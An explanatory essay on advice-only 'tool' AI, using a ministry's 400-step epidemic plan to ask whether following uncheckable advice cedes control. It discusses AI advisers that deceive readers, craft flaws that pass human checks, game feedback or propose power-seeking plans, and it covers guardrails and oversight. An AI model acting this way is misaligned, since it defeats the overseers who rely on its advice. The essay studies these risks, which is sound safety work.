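# When people follow AI advice they cannot check: is it the same as handing over control?

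## Advice-only AI and why it was proposed

In an advice-only deployment, an artificial intelligence (AI) system answers questions or recommends actions, and a person decides whether to act. A navigation app, for example, suggests a route, and the driver chooses whether to take it. Some researchers and philanthropists have proposed the same arrangement for systems far more capable than people, to use what such systems can work out without giving them the power to act on it. Critics reply that people who follow advice they cannot judge have still given the system control of the outcome.

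Suppose a health ministry facing an epidemic asks a superhuman system, one more capable than any human expert at the task, how to stop the spread. The system returns a plan of 400 steps. Some look ordinary, such as closing certain schools for certain weeks. Others set the order in which districts receive vaccine, change the vaccine's formula, name suppliers or specify the wording of public announcements. Many steps depend on one another. Step 212, for example, might make sense only if steps 90 to 130 have already reduced infections. The system carries out none of the steps. The minister may adopt the plan, remove parts of it, ask for a different one or ignore it.

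### Oracles, tools and agents

An adviser here is any party, human or machine, that recommends a choice but has no right to put it into effect. An oracle is an AI system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. An agent pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out. Under delegation, the ministry would have given the system the right to run the epidemic response, and its choices would have taken effect without anybody's approval.

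The word "tool" got its special meaning in this debate from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation in a form the user can follow, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well on P.

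In the ministry's case, P might be the number of infections averted within a year, and D the available case reports and hospital records. Both programs could arrive at the same 400 steps. The agent would then start placing orders and issuing closure notices, while the tool would only print the list with its forecasts.

A tool in this sense fits the definition of an oracle, but Karnofsky did not want readers to confuse the two. The oracle paper he had in mind, *Thinking inside the box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), starts from the worry that there is no strong reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level, and that a system well above it could direct the future according to flawed goals. A general solution had proved harder than expected, so the three examined one restricted design, a system that only answers questions, and the ways people might control it.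 They found considerable challenges even there. As Karnofsky read them, they had assumed an agent with drives of its own, locked in a box. Because his tool has no drives, it has no reason to trick anyone, though it may misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

### The hope behind tool AI

The idea of advice-only AI grew out of an argument about donations to the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. In 2011 Karnofsky discussed the charity's merits with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In their published exchange, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate how the world would respond to different actions could not simply report the answer. He pictured a two-line program that would predict the result of a hypothetical action and then print the prediction.

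Tallinn objected that computing an answer might itself have side effects if the system took over resources to do so. Somebody could also attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly questioned the oracle and carried out whatever it answered, which would turn the pair into a powerful agent. Karnofsky agreed that such a machine would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world.

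Karnofsky used Google Maps as his main example of advice-only AI in both 2011 and 2012. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Users who dislike that route can change the settings to get another. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software works this way or easily could. Watson, the program that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had to speak its answers on the show, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each instead. He also thought, with less confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring options before executing any of them, so a programmer could leave out the execution step.

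Keeping the AI from acting matters so much because a mistake could be catastrophic. The Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to give an AI goals in harmony with human ones and then let it act. Karnofsky imagined that project going as well as it could, with a formal argument that the goals were right and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check it. He still put the chance of a catastrophic result above 90%. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and here nobody could run an experiment first. Tallinn, who disagreed with him about a good deal, had made the related point that sudden jumps in machine capability are one-way transitions that people can neither correct nor reverse.

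With a tool, by contrast, a bad plan has no effect until a person acts on it. The ministry could question the forecasts, try the first ten steps in one district, watch the infection counts and stop if they rose. It would keep most of the value of the system's calculations and could learn from small errors before making large ones, but all of this assumes that somebody at the ministry can recognise an error.

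### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He renamed the tool a "planning Oracle" and argued that its short English description hid four components that nobody had explained: a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world good enough to predict where actions lead, a method for finding good plans among far too many to examine, and a way to explain the chosen plan to a person.

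Problems begin with the search for a plan. Even a route planner does not examine every route, and a planner for open-ended problems could examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of moves does, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position within 20. Because the planner could not examine every option, its plan would reflect the peculiarities of its search as well as the goal the user typed in.

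Explaining the plan is harder still. If a player asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that a formula has scored. If a planning oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the people who asked may be unable to verify that the molecule will fold as promised. Requiring the plan to be understandable creates another problem, because the system then selects its explanations by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed a grim example from an online commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system reports that death is near and unavoidable, the patient commits suicide, and by the system's own measure the disease is gone at no cost. A system that instead scores explanations only by how good the eventual outcome is may pick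 a useful falsehood. Yudkowsky called the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else "just more English" until someone turns it into mathematics.

He also doubted that software naturally tends to advise rather than act. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because consulting a person is usually more trouble than it is worth. Karnofsky had already responded to a similar worry, that developers racing for power would build agents whatever the risk. He answered that people so careless would be unlikely to apply the Singularity Institute's safety theory either. That may be true, but it does not show that an advice-only arrangement would survive competition.

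Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he left open whether a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. He also wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what people gain, and how much, when a person approves a machine's suggestion, but had not made much progress.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper, developed the point about explanations in *Tools versus agents* (2012). An effective plan would be a list of instructions, such as to fund a particular laboratory, run a particular algorithm and send a certain email to a politician, that did not state the outcome. Users would have to judge the plan by the system's own summary. They could not train the system by picking the better summaries, because they would not know what was being summarized.

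Armstrong found one real difference between a tool and an agent. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one after another. A tool would gain nothing by proposing such a plan, even in disguise, because the people following it would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. By the same reasoning, though, a tool would do better to propose plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late, and Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

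Much of this disagreement depends on what the system scores. Armstrong's argument is strong if the system ranks a plan by what would happen once people had read it and reacted. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to rank a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, without counting the reader's reaction. Keeping the plan's results separate from the reader's reaction is easy for a road route, since a line on a map needs almost no explaining. For a plan with 400 interlocking steps, much of the work is choosing what to tell the minister, and the designers must give the system some standard for choosing.

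### Scientist AI

A current version of the idea, called Scientist AI, is meant to make honesty that standard. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, and his co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The system would explain and predict but pursue no goals. Their motive resembles Karnofsky's. Because people might irreversibly lose control of AI agents, and nobody can say how likely that is, they recommend a safer approach that still delivers much of the benefit.

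The design has two main parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track uncertainty explicitly. A forecast can change what it forecasts, as when an election prediction sways voters. To prevent this, the system can make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

Bengio and colleagues described three uses for a Scientist AI: helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and supporting research on how to build even more capable systems safely. When it helps a human researcher, a Scientist AI is an adviser. When it checks agents, a role they call a guardrail, it estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm, and the action is blocked if that probability exceeds a limit people have set. Because no person has to review each action,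 this use is not strictly advice-only.

The guardrail has drawn much of the attention in 2026. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) described a system built to watch, judge and block the models organisations already run. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the wider architecture such a system would need. In that architecture, Scientist AI makes forecasts about proposed actions, such as deploying a software patch, and is surrounded by independent verification and operational controls.

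Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. On September 16, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero will use the money for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

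*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave a formal safety argument for the core model, called the Predictor. The Predictor's training data distinguish claims from facts. An ordinary document enters as a record that a certain source made a certain statement on a certain date, so the model learns to explain expressions of human goals as evidence and is less likely to adopt them. Training also never uses the consequences of deploying an answer, so it cannot reward a prediction for its effects.

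Under these conditions, a Predictor could cause serious harm despite a guardrail only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The authors argue that such patterns are rare among the models that training starts from, and that training does not directly favor them. They prove from assumptions like these that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor.

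This directly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about a system that selects answers for their effect on the reader. How far it settles the worry in practice depends partly on components that the paper specifies only as requirements, including the step that separates claims from facts. The proof also covers only hidden goals inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave out harm from people misusing an honest Predictor and from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They add that someone could still build the Predictor into an agent.

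If the ministry asked such a system about its 400-step plan, it might get back a 93% probability that infections will fall below a given level by spring if officials follow the plan. If the safety argument holds, the ministry would have good reason to believe that no hidden aim influenced the figure, but it would still need another way to check whether the figure was right.

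## The argument, premise by premise

The ministry with its 400 steps and its 93% forecast still has to decide what to do. The critics' argument that following advice it cannot judge would hand control to the system has four premises:

1. On some questions, people cannot tell a good recommendation from a harmful one.
2. On those questions, they follow the recommendation anyway.
3. Whoever's output settles an outcome controls it.
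4. Delegating the decision would give no more control than that.

It follows that on those questions an AI that only advises has as much control as an AI with the right to decide. A further premise makes this conclusion matter in practice:

5. The most valuable advice lies among those questions.

If premise 5 were false, the ministry could accept the conclusion and lose little. It would ask the AI about school closures, check the answers against past epidemics, and leave vaccine chemistry to its own staff.

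Premise 1 concerns uncheckable recommendations. A recommendation is uncheckable if the recipient could not detect a serious flaw in it, if there were one, with the time and help available. Even an excellent recommendation can be uncheckable. For example, a new vaccine formula is uncheckable if the ministry's chemists would have approved a harmful formula just as readily. People disagree about how common such cases are, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks checking is easier than the critics suppose.

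The argument works only if premise 2 holds for the same questions as premise 1. It does not apply to a ministry that sets aside every recommendation it cannot judge, although that ministry loses any benefit those recommendations would have brought. Experiments on how often people follow AI advice give mixed results.

Premise 3 uses "control" in a thin sense that requires no intention. If a nurse gives a drug whenever a thermometer reads above 39°C, the thermometer controls the decision in this sense. This is not worrying, because the reading depends almost entirely on the patient's temperature. An AI system's recommendation may depend on anything the system acquired in training, including aims that nobody wanted. Bengio and his co-authors are in effect trying to make their Predictor more like the thermometer.

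The idea behind premise 3 came up in a written conversation between Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky in September 2021. Ngo, an AI researcher and the more hopeful of the two, suggested a planner that, like Karnofsky's tool, would only write down its plans. Yudkowsky asked why that would be safer. If a superintelligence designs tiny machines built from proteins, he saw no obvious difference between a system that sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose users read the sequences and retype them into an email. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* extends the point to physical work. People who carry out an AI's instructions are its actuators, the parts that turn its output into movement, and they can take part in a process without understanding where it leads.

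Premise 4 is strongest for a single decision that nobody can reverse. If the minister approves whatever the system recommends, removing the approval step would not change the decision. The comparison is weaker for a long plan because, as Armstrong pointed out, people can stop halfway.

### Measuring an adviser's control

People do not always follow advice or always ignore it, so the argument needs a measure that allows for cases in between. The degree of control is the chance that people choose option A when the adviser recommends A, minus the chance that they choose A when it recommends B:

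C = P(A chosen | adviser recommends A) − P(A chosen | adviser recommends B)

Suppose one step of the ministry's plan determines whether the northern or the southern district receives vaccine first. The ministry picks the north 95% of the time if the system recommends the north, and 15% of the time if it recommends the south. The system's degree of control is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. Under full delegation, the system's choice always takes effect, so its degree of control is 1 − 0 = 1. If the minister comes from the north and will send the vaccine there whatever the system recommends, its degree of control is 1 − 1 = 0.

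The example of the northern minister shows why both terms matter. When the system recommends the north, the minister appears to follow its advice but would have chosen the north anyway. We cannot infer the system's degree of control from a record of approvals, because that control depends on what the ministry would have done with a different recommendation.

A record of refusals is no better. Suppose 100 steps of the plan are choices between two options, and the system recommends the better option on 90 of them. A minister who approves everything gets 90 right. Another minister wants to look independent, so she picks ten steps at random and takes the opposite option on each. On average, nine of her refusals replace a good choice with a bad one and one does the reverse, which leaves 82 good choices. A third minister, who can recognise bad recommendations, also refuses ten times and gets all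 100 right.

| How the minister responds | Refusals | Good choices | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 90 | 1 |
| Refuses ten steps by lottery | 10 | 82 | 0.8 |
| Refuses by tossing a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses only bad recommendations | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The lottery does take some control away from the system, but the ministry gets nothing in return. On any one step, an option now goes through 90% of the time if the system recommends it and 10% of the time if the system recommends against it. If the system is right with probability p and the minister refuses at random with probability r, the share of good choices is p − r(2p − 1), which falls as r rises if the system is right more than half the time. A minister who knew that the system was wrong more than half the time would do better to stop asking it.

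The last two rows have the same degree of control for opposite reasons. The coin-tosser removes the system's influence by discarding its knowledge, while the minister who recognises bad advice takes the better option whatever the system recommends. A low degree of control therefore does not prove good oversight either. Predictable defiance does not help, because if a minister always does the opposite, the degree of control is −1, and a system that knew this could get any result by recommending the reverse.

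### Refusal without judgment

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, draw a similar distinction for experiments on AI advice. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. They divide the loss in people's performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To isolate discrimination loss, they compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often, but always in the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage. In the ministry, the lottery and the minister who recognises bad advice both refuse ten times, so the lottery's 18 fewer good choices are a discrimination loss.

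Bail courts provide a real case similar to the lottery. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

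For nearly 70% of the judges, the overrides were no better than random, even though those figures look like vigorous oversight. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone at the same release rate, and the other 10% did better. These skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have identified them from their override rates. They seem to have done better because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked.

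Judges released 88% of defendants when the algorithm recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention. This difference of 0.34 does not quite measure the algorithm's degree of control, because the two groups carried different risks and judges would have treated them differently without any algorithm. However, Angelova and her co-authors found that release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation switched. Defendants just above and just below that score are nearly alike, so the recommendation itself must have had some effect.

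High rates of refusal can also come from a general reluctance to take advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. When the AI wrongly contradicted people's first judgment, they rejected its advice 80% of the time, but they also rejected 66% of the advice that correctly contradicted them. The paper's model separates people's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the researchers found that people fell short on both.

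Presenting an AI's output as a recommendation may change how readily people accept it without improving their ability to tell whether it is correct. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants demanded strong evidence before accepting something when the system made no recommendation. Designs built around recommendations made them accept more readily, but no better at telling correct cases from incorrect ones.

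### Flaws that pass every check

An average over many recommendations can hide a more serious problem. Suppose the ministry has a standard vaccine formula that it knows is safe, and the system might recommend that formula or one of two alternatives. The first alternative contains a known poison. The second causes organ damage after five years, which no available test would reveal.

The ministry's chemists detect the poison every time and go back to the standard formula. The system's degree of control over the choice between the standard formula and the poisoned one is 0, because patients get the standard formula whichever of the two it recommends. But the chemists have no grounds for rejecting the slow-acting formula, so the ministry uses whichever of the two remaining formulas the system recommends. The system's degree of control over that choice is 1, as it would be under delegation. An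 auditor would see a perfect record, because the chemists caught every detectable flaw.

How much this matters depends on where the flaws come from. If they are accidents, spread evenly over 100 kinds, and the chemists can detect 99 of those kinds, then checking removes 99% of the harm. An adversarial adviser, which chooses what it says so that its flaws will pass the recipient's checks, would use only the kind the chemists can't detect, so checking would remove none of the harm.

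A system can end up behaving this way without a plan to deceive anyone. Ngo described how this could happen while trying to predict Yudkowsky's reply. If developers improve a planner by giving it feedback on its plans, nothing ensures that it learns to make good plans rather than plans that get good feedback. A flawed plan can get good feedback when the people judging it cannot see the flaw.

### Why the best advice may be the hardest to check

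Yudkowsky made a well-known case for premise 5 in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Points 28 to 30 concern people's ability to check what such a system produces. In point 28 he says that an AGI smarter than people in some field will consider options they do not, so they cannot review everything it examined or foresee all the consequences of its output. In point 29 he adds that the output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell from inspecting the output whether the results will be good.

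Point 30 poses a dilemma about using an AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky argues that if people can understand all the effects of the system's plan before it goes ahead, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. They could not be sure of all the effects even if the plan came from an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. If the system is stronger, its plan draws on facts that it has worked out and they have not, so they cannot check it. Later in the list, he compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they would not know the physics.

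The dilemma sets a very high standard for checking. Nobody understands all the effects of an ordinary tax reform, and the ministry needs only to catch serious flaws. For some problems, such as the Rubik's Cube, checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Yudkowsky accepted this for mathematics when he talked with Ngo, since a computer can check a formal proof whatever kind of mind produced it. He said that if a machine-readable proof were enough to save the world, he would switch to that research immediately, but he knew of no such proof. He thought scientific problems looked much harder, partly because people have to judge the answers and partly because the system must form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments.

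The dilemma is strongest for plans that interact with the whole of society, and weaker for advice that produces something people can test in isolation. A vaccine formula falls in between, because a trial can reveal harm that appears within a year but not harm that appears after five.

Premise 5 also has a more ordinary form that does not involve saving the world. Organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to make better decisions than their experts do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that the people whose limits the system was supposed to overcome then become its overseers. They will not necessarily fail, because a person may catch errors in work that he or she could not have produced. But the wider the gap in ability between the system and its overseers, the less anyone should take the overseers' competence for granted.

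### The search for a powerful plan

A related claim is that a plan can be dangerous before a person or machine decides to carry it out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation in which John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagined a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve gaining power and resources, which are useful for almost any difficult goal. Most ways of gaining them would be bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan can cure cancer while ignoring other things people value. An oracle that just reports a plan from near the top of the list would probably report a harmful one.

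An optimistic researcher might offer to read the plans and discard the harmful ones. The two objected that the researcher might be unable to tell which plans were harmful, and would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Wentworth thought that people picture an oracle producing 100 plans, perhaps half of them reasonable, when in fact good plans are extremely rare among the possibilities. Training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans could make matters worse if some of those plans were harmful.

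Yudkowsky put the same idea to Ngo in 2021, arguing that the danger comes from how hard a system has to work to find its plan. He gave the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. The program is safe but useless, because producing that output requires no search. He granted that a planner built to consider only hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent, but thought it would still be dangerous, partly because one extra command could make it act, much as Tallinn had warned a decade earlier.

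Ngo objected in the comments on the post that the argument proves too much. The reasoning has the same structure if "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", yet chess programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. He was willing to suppose that the argument worked for a plan to take over the galaxy. That left the question of whether curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy or winning at chess, and why.

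Other commenters answered that a chess program can consider only chess moves, so its designers can state the goal exactly and rule out everything else. This is a good reason to treat chess differently, and it suggests that the ministry's plan belongs with the dangerous cases, since its steps involve suppliers, public announcements and the movements of millions of people. Still, Wentworth's claim is about most possible plans, and the plans a particular system proposes may not be typical of them. A system that learned to plan from human examples would not draw evenly from all possible plans, and many of its plans might resemble things people have already done safely.

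One commenter doubted that an oracle could lay out a full plan for such a problem. Each step depends on how the earlier ones turn out, and there are soon too many possibilities to write down. Unless the oracle failed, it would have to propose running another AI that could react to events, or ask for new observations and return one instruction at a time, probably without a clear reason. In the second case, the commenter wrote, calling the system an "oracle" does little except reassure people. A ministry using it this way would report new infection counts each week and receive the next week's orders, and nobody would have a complete plan to inspect.

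### Which premise each reply attacks

A defender of advice-only AI could deny premise 1 for a large class of questions. The adviser could supply a certificate, which is extra information, such as a formal proof, that lets a weaker party confirm the answer by a reliable procedure. If certificates were available for most valuable advice, premise 5 would fail too, and the ministry could safely ignore any recommendation without one.

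Spot checks are a more modest challenge to premise 1. The ministry cannot examine all 400 steps closely, but it might examine 20 of them and learn enough to decide whether to trust the other 380. This works only if someone who inspects the right step carefully enough can see a serious flaw. But the chemists would pass the slow-acting vaccine even if they inspected it.

Someone can defend following the system's advice by appealing to its track record, without disputing premises 1 to 4. If the system's plans have ended five earlier epidemics, the ministry has a reason to adopt the sixth plan without understanding it, and a sensible minister may want the system to have a degree of control close to 1. Someone who makes this defence accepts that the adviser has as much control as a delegate, but thinks its record justifies that control. The minister's approval then adds no protection on the questions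 she cannot judge, and the outcome depends on how well success in five epidemics predicts success in the next.

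## What it means to be unable to check a recommendation

The slow-acting vaccine is uncheckable because the example rules out every test that could reveal the harm. Real recommendations are seldom so clear-cut, and whether the ministry can check one depends partly on how its staff try to do so. They could redo the work, follow the system's reasoning, foresee the consequences, or try the recommendation and observe the result. A recommendation is uncheckable only if all four methods would miss a serious flaw.

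### Four ways to check

The ministry's own epidemiologists could redo the work by solving the problem from scratch and comparing their answer with the system's, without having to trust anything the system wrote. But this takes about as much effort as having no adviser, and it is impossible if the ministry asked the system because nobody else could solve the problem. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because two good epidemic plans may have almost no steps in common.

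Redoing work is sometimes easier than checking it. In 1977, Appel and Haken published a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match (the four-colour theorem). The proof's diagrams contained many small mistakes. According to *Question about theoretical physics*, a message on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas later decided that proving the theorem again by the same general strategy would be less painful than checking the original. They could do this because they understood the strategy, but a ministry given a superhuman plan might not understand the strategy behind it.

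Checking a recommendation by following the adviser's reasons usually takes less work than finding the answer independently, because the adviser has already made the discoveries and the reader only has to judge each step. This check fails when a false step looks true. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before anyone showed that it contained such a step.

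Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. If one region is removed, four colours are enough for the rest. The hard case comes when the removed region has five neighbours that use all four colours, which leaves no colour for the region. To free a colour, Kempe would start from a red neighbour, for example, find every region connected to it through a chain of red and green regions, and swap red and green throughout that patch. The neighbour turns green, and the map is still properly coloured.

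If two of the five neighbours are red, the method needs two swaps. *The Four-Colour Theorem*, a set of notes on graph theory, explains that one swap causes no problems, but the second can conflict with the first and leave two adjacent regions the same colour. Kempe's argument proves only that five colours are enough.

Kempe was not trying to deceive anyone, and his readers were experts. Testing the result would not have helped them either, because the theorem is true and no map they coloured would have needed a fifth colour.

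Foreseeing the consequences means predicting what will happen if people carry out the recommendation, whatever reasons the adviser gave. How hard this is depends on how well people already understand the relevant part of the world, and the method fails if the recommendation relies on something they do not know. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader cannot predict what an air conditioner will do from its design, because he or she does not know that a compressed fluid cools as it expands.

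In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner mainly to make a point about human minds. He argues that people understand their own minds poorly, as hypnosis and optical illusions suggest, so they could see a superintelligence's whole strategy for influencing them and still not understand why it worked. If he is right, the steps that look simplest may be among the hardest to check. For example, any official can read a public announcement, but it is much harder to predict how millions of people will react to it.

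The thirteenth-century reader could still build the machine, switch it on and feel the air. People can try a recommendation without understanding why it works, so trying it is the most powerful check when a failure would waste little and endanger no one.

AI-designed proteins are a good example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins that general-purpose AI models designed to bind (attach to) chosen target molecules. The tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 11% of such designs bind their targets.

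An adviser that is wrong 89% of the time is useful in a laboratory, though it would be disastrous for a minister who had to follow its first suggestion. A failed protein design harms nobody, and the researchers can move on to the next. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 20 binds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. However, a binding test does not show whether a protein damages the liver, for example, so developing a medicine from the protein would take further trials, which are slower and riskier.

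### Plans that allow only one try

Now suppose the ministry must choose a vaccine for the whole country before the epidemic peaks, and has time for only one attempt. With the same 11% success rate, it would have an 89% chance of failing, and it would learn of the failure only after the harm was done.

Yudkowsky traces most of the danger from advanced AI to this difference. He thinks people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which safety ideas were right, but a mistake that kills everyone allows no second attempt. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that people must get the first critical try right, and that they usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing the failures. But he expected them to learn a great deal from experiments beforehand. Yudkowsky also accepts that people can learn from weaker systems,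 so the two disagree mainly about how much of that knowledge will still apply to stronger ones. The ministry has the same problem on a smaller scale. A trial in one district could test the first ten steps, but it could not show how all 400 would interact across the country.

Even after a failure, people may not be able to tell which part caused it. In the comments on his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth imagined a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product. The product fails if any part is faulty, and the company cannot afford to test it repeatedly. When it fails, the worker who made one connector does not know whether that connector was good, and finding out would be a large project. If infections rose after the ministry carried out its plan, officials would have 400 steps to investigate.

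### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano thinks checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. He said Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify an AI's plans was probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

When a reader asked for examples of work that is easier to check than to do, Christiano gave several. Confirming that general relativity explains known observations is far easier than inventing the theory. Customers can judge software more easily than write it if they can use it, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. Anyone who can run experiments on a new graphics chip or quantum computer can find out whether it works without knowing how to build one. Christiano believed the same was true of philosophy and forecasting but acknowledged that the evidence there was less objective.

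In his clearest examples, the checker can try the product or compare the theory with experiments. These examples are good evidence that people can check AI advice in fields with fast, informative tests, but weaker evidence that they can check a plan they can judge only by reading it.

Wentworth gives almost no credence to Christiano's view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he argues that the hard part of checking is often knowing what to look for. If he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as the refrigerator or his flip-flops, he would expect to find a flaw that he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. He expects the same to happen when people hand AI safety research over to AI systems, since they do not know what to look for there either.

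One example is a portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows hot air out of the room and so draws warm air in from outside through any gaps. According to *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, it was nevertheless the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, averaging 4.7 stars with only four one-star reviews out of 104. The buyers had tried the product and seen the result, but did not know what to compare it with. A reader who owned the same model disagreed that it was a bad product, saying it had cooled their home by about 10°C during a heatwave of about 40°C, which made the place livable.

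Both can be right because they apply different standards. The owner could tell that the machine worked but not that it was the best design for the money. Another reader similarly said that, with enough research, anyone could find ways to improve almost any household product, but that a buyer with limited time only wants one that makes life better.

The control argument concerns serious flaws, such as a poisoned vaccine, rather than minor ones, such as a mediocre refrigerator. But people can miss a serious flaw for the same reason they miss a minor one. For example, if officials do not think to ask whether a vaccine causes organ damage after five years, they will not design a trial that could detect it.

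Wentworth's example of outsourced software is closer to the ministry's problem. A client who receives a large piece of code needs to know that it does what they want and has no security holes. Tools for formal proof can help in principle, but Wentworth thinks stating the requirements precisely enough often takes as much work as writing the code. One commenter suggested that checking code can be harder than writing it because programmers can keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever methods somebody else chose.

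A reviewer can also refuse recommendations that are hard to check. In a reply to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a commenter gave the example of checking that a pile of sand is more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. The ministry could send back any step that its experts found unclear and ask for a simpler version.

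This policy takes time and makes the ministry miss some good advice, but it protects the ministry from flaws that its experts suspect, though not from a flawed step that looks clear and correct. One of Wentworth's readers thought that a good reviewer would seldom miss such a flaw, but a whole profession can, as it did with Kempe's proof.

### Flaws designed to pass

Most of Christiano's examples involve people who were trying to do good work. Several commenters objected that the examples don't generalise to an adviser that is trying to deceive. One cited Kempe's proof and added that subtle flaws are much more likely in something designed to mislead. Another expected that in fields such as espionage and fraud, checking the work would be at least as hard as doing it.

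Christiano answered that someone could probably build a chip that only seemed useful, but that this looked much harder than building a useful one. He also thought that if somebody else explained the chip's flaw, recognising that the explanation was correct would be much easier than designing the deceptive chip had been. His answer is convincing for chips, because customers can run their own programs on them, but less so for a vaccine that does its damage after five years. Making a harmful vaccine that passes a one-year trial might be no harder than making a safe one.

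A separate discussion, about AI-written proposals for safety research, focused on how many bad proposals look good. In one participant's made-up example, 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that chose at random among the promising ones would almost never choose a correct one. More time would help, but perhaps not enough. If five years of expert study reduced the number of persuasive proposals to 2¹⁵⁰, there would still be about 2⁵⁰ for every correct one.

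Another participant replied that this reasoning applies equally to proposals by people, and suggested asking instead how a dishonest human expert would behave. In a short review, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. In a long review with well-informed critics, the participant expected good work to become easier quite soon, depending on the kind of work. The made-up figures also assume that the system picks at random. A system that honestly tries to find the truth would produce correct proposals far more often than the count suggests, so the figures apply to a system selected only for looking good.

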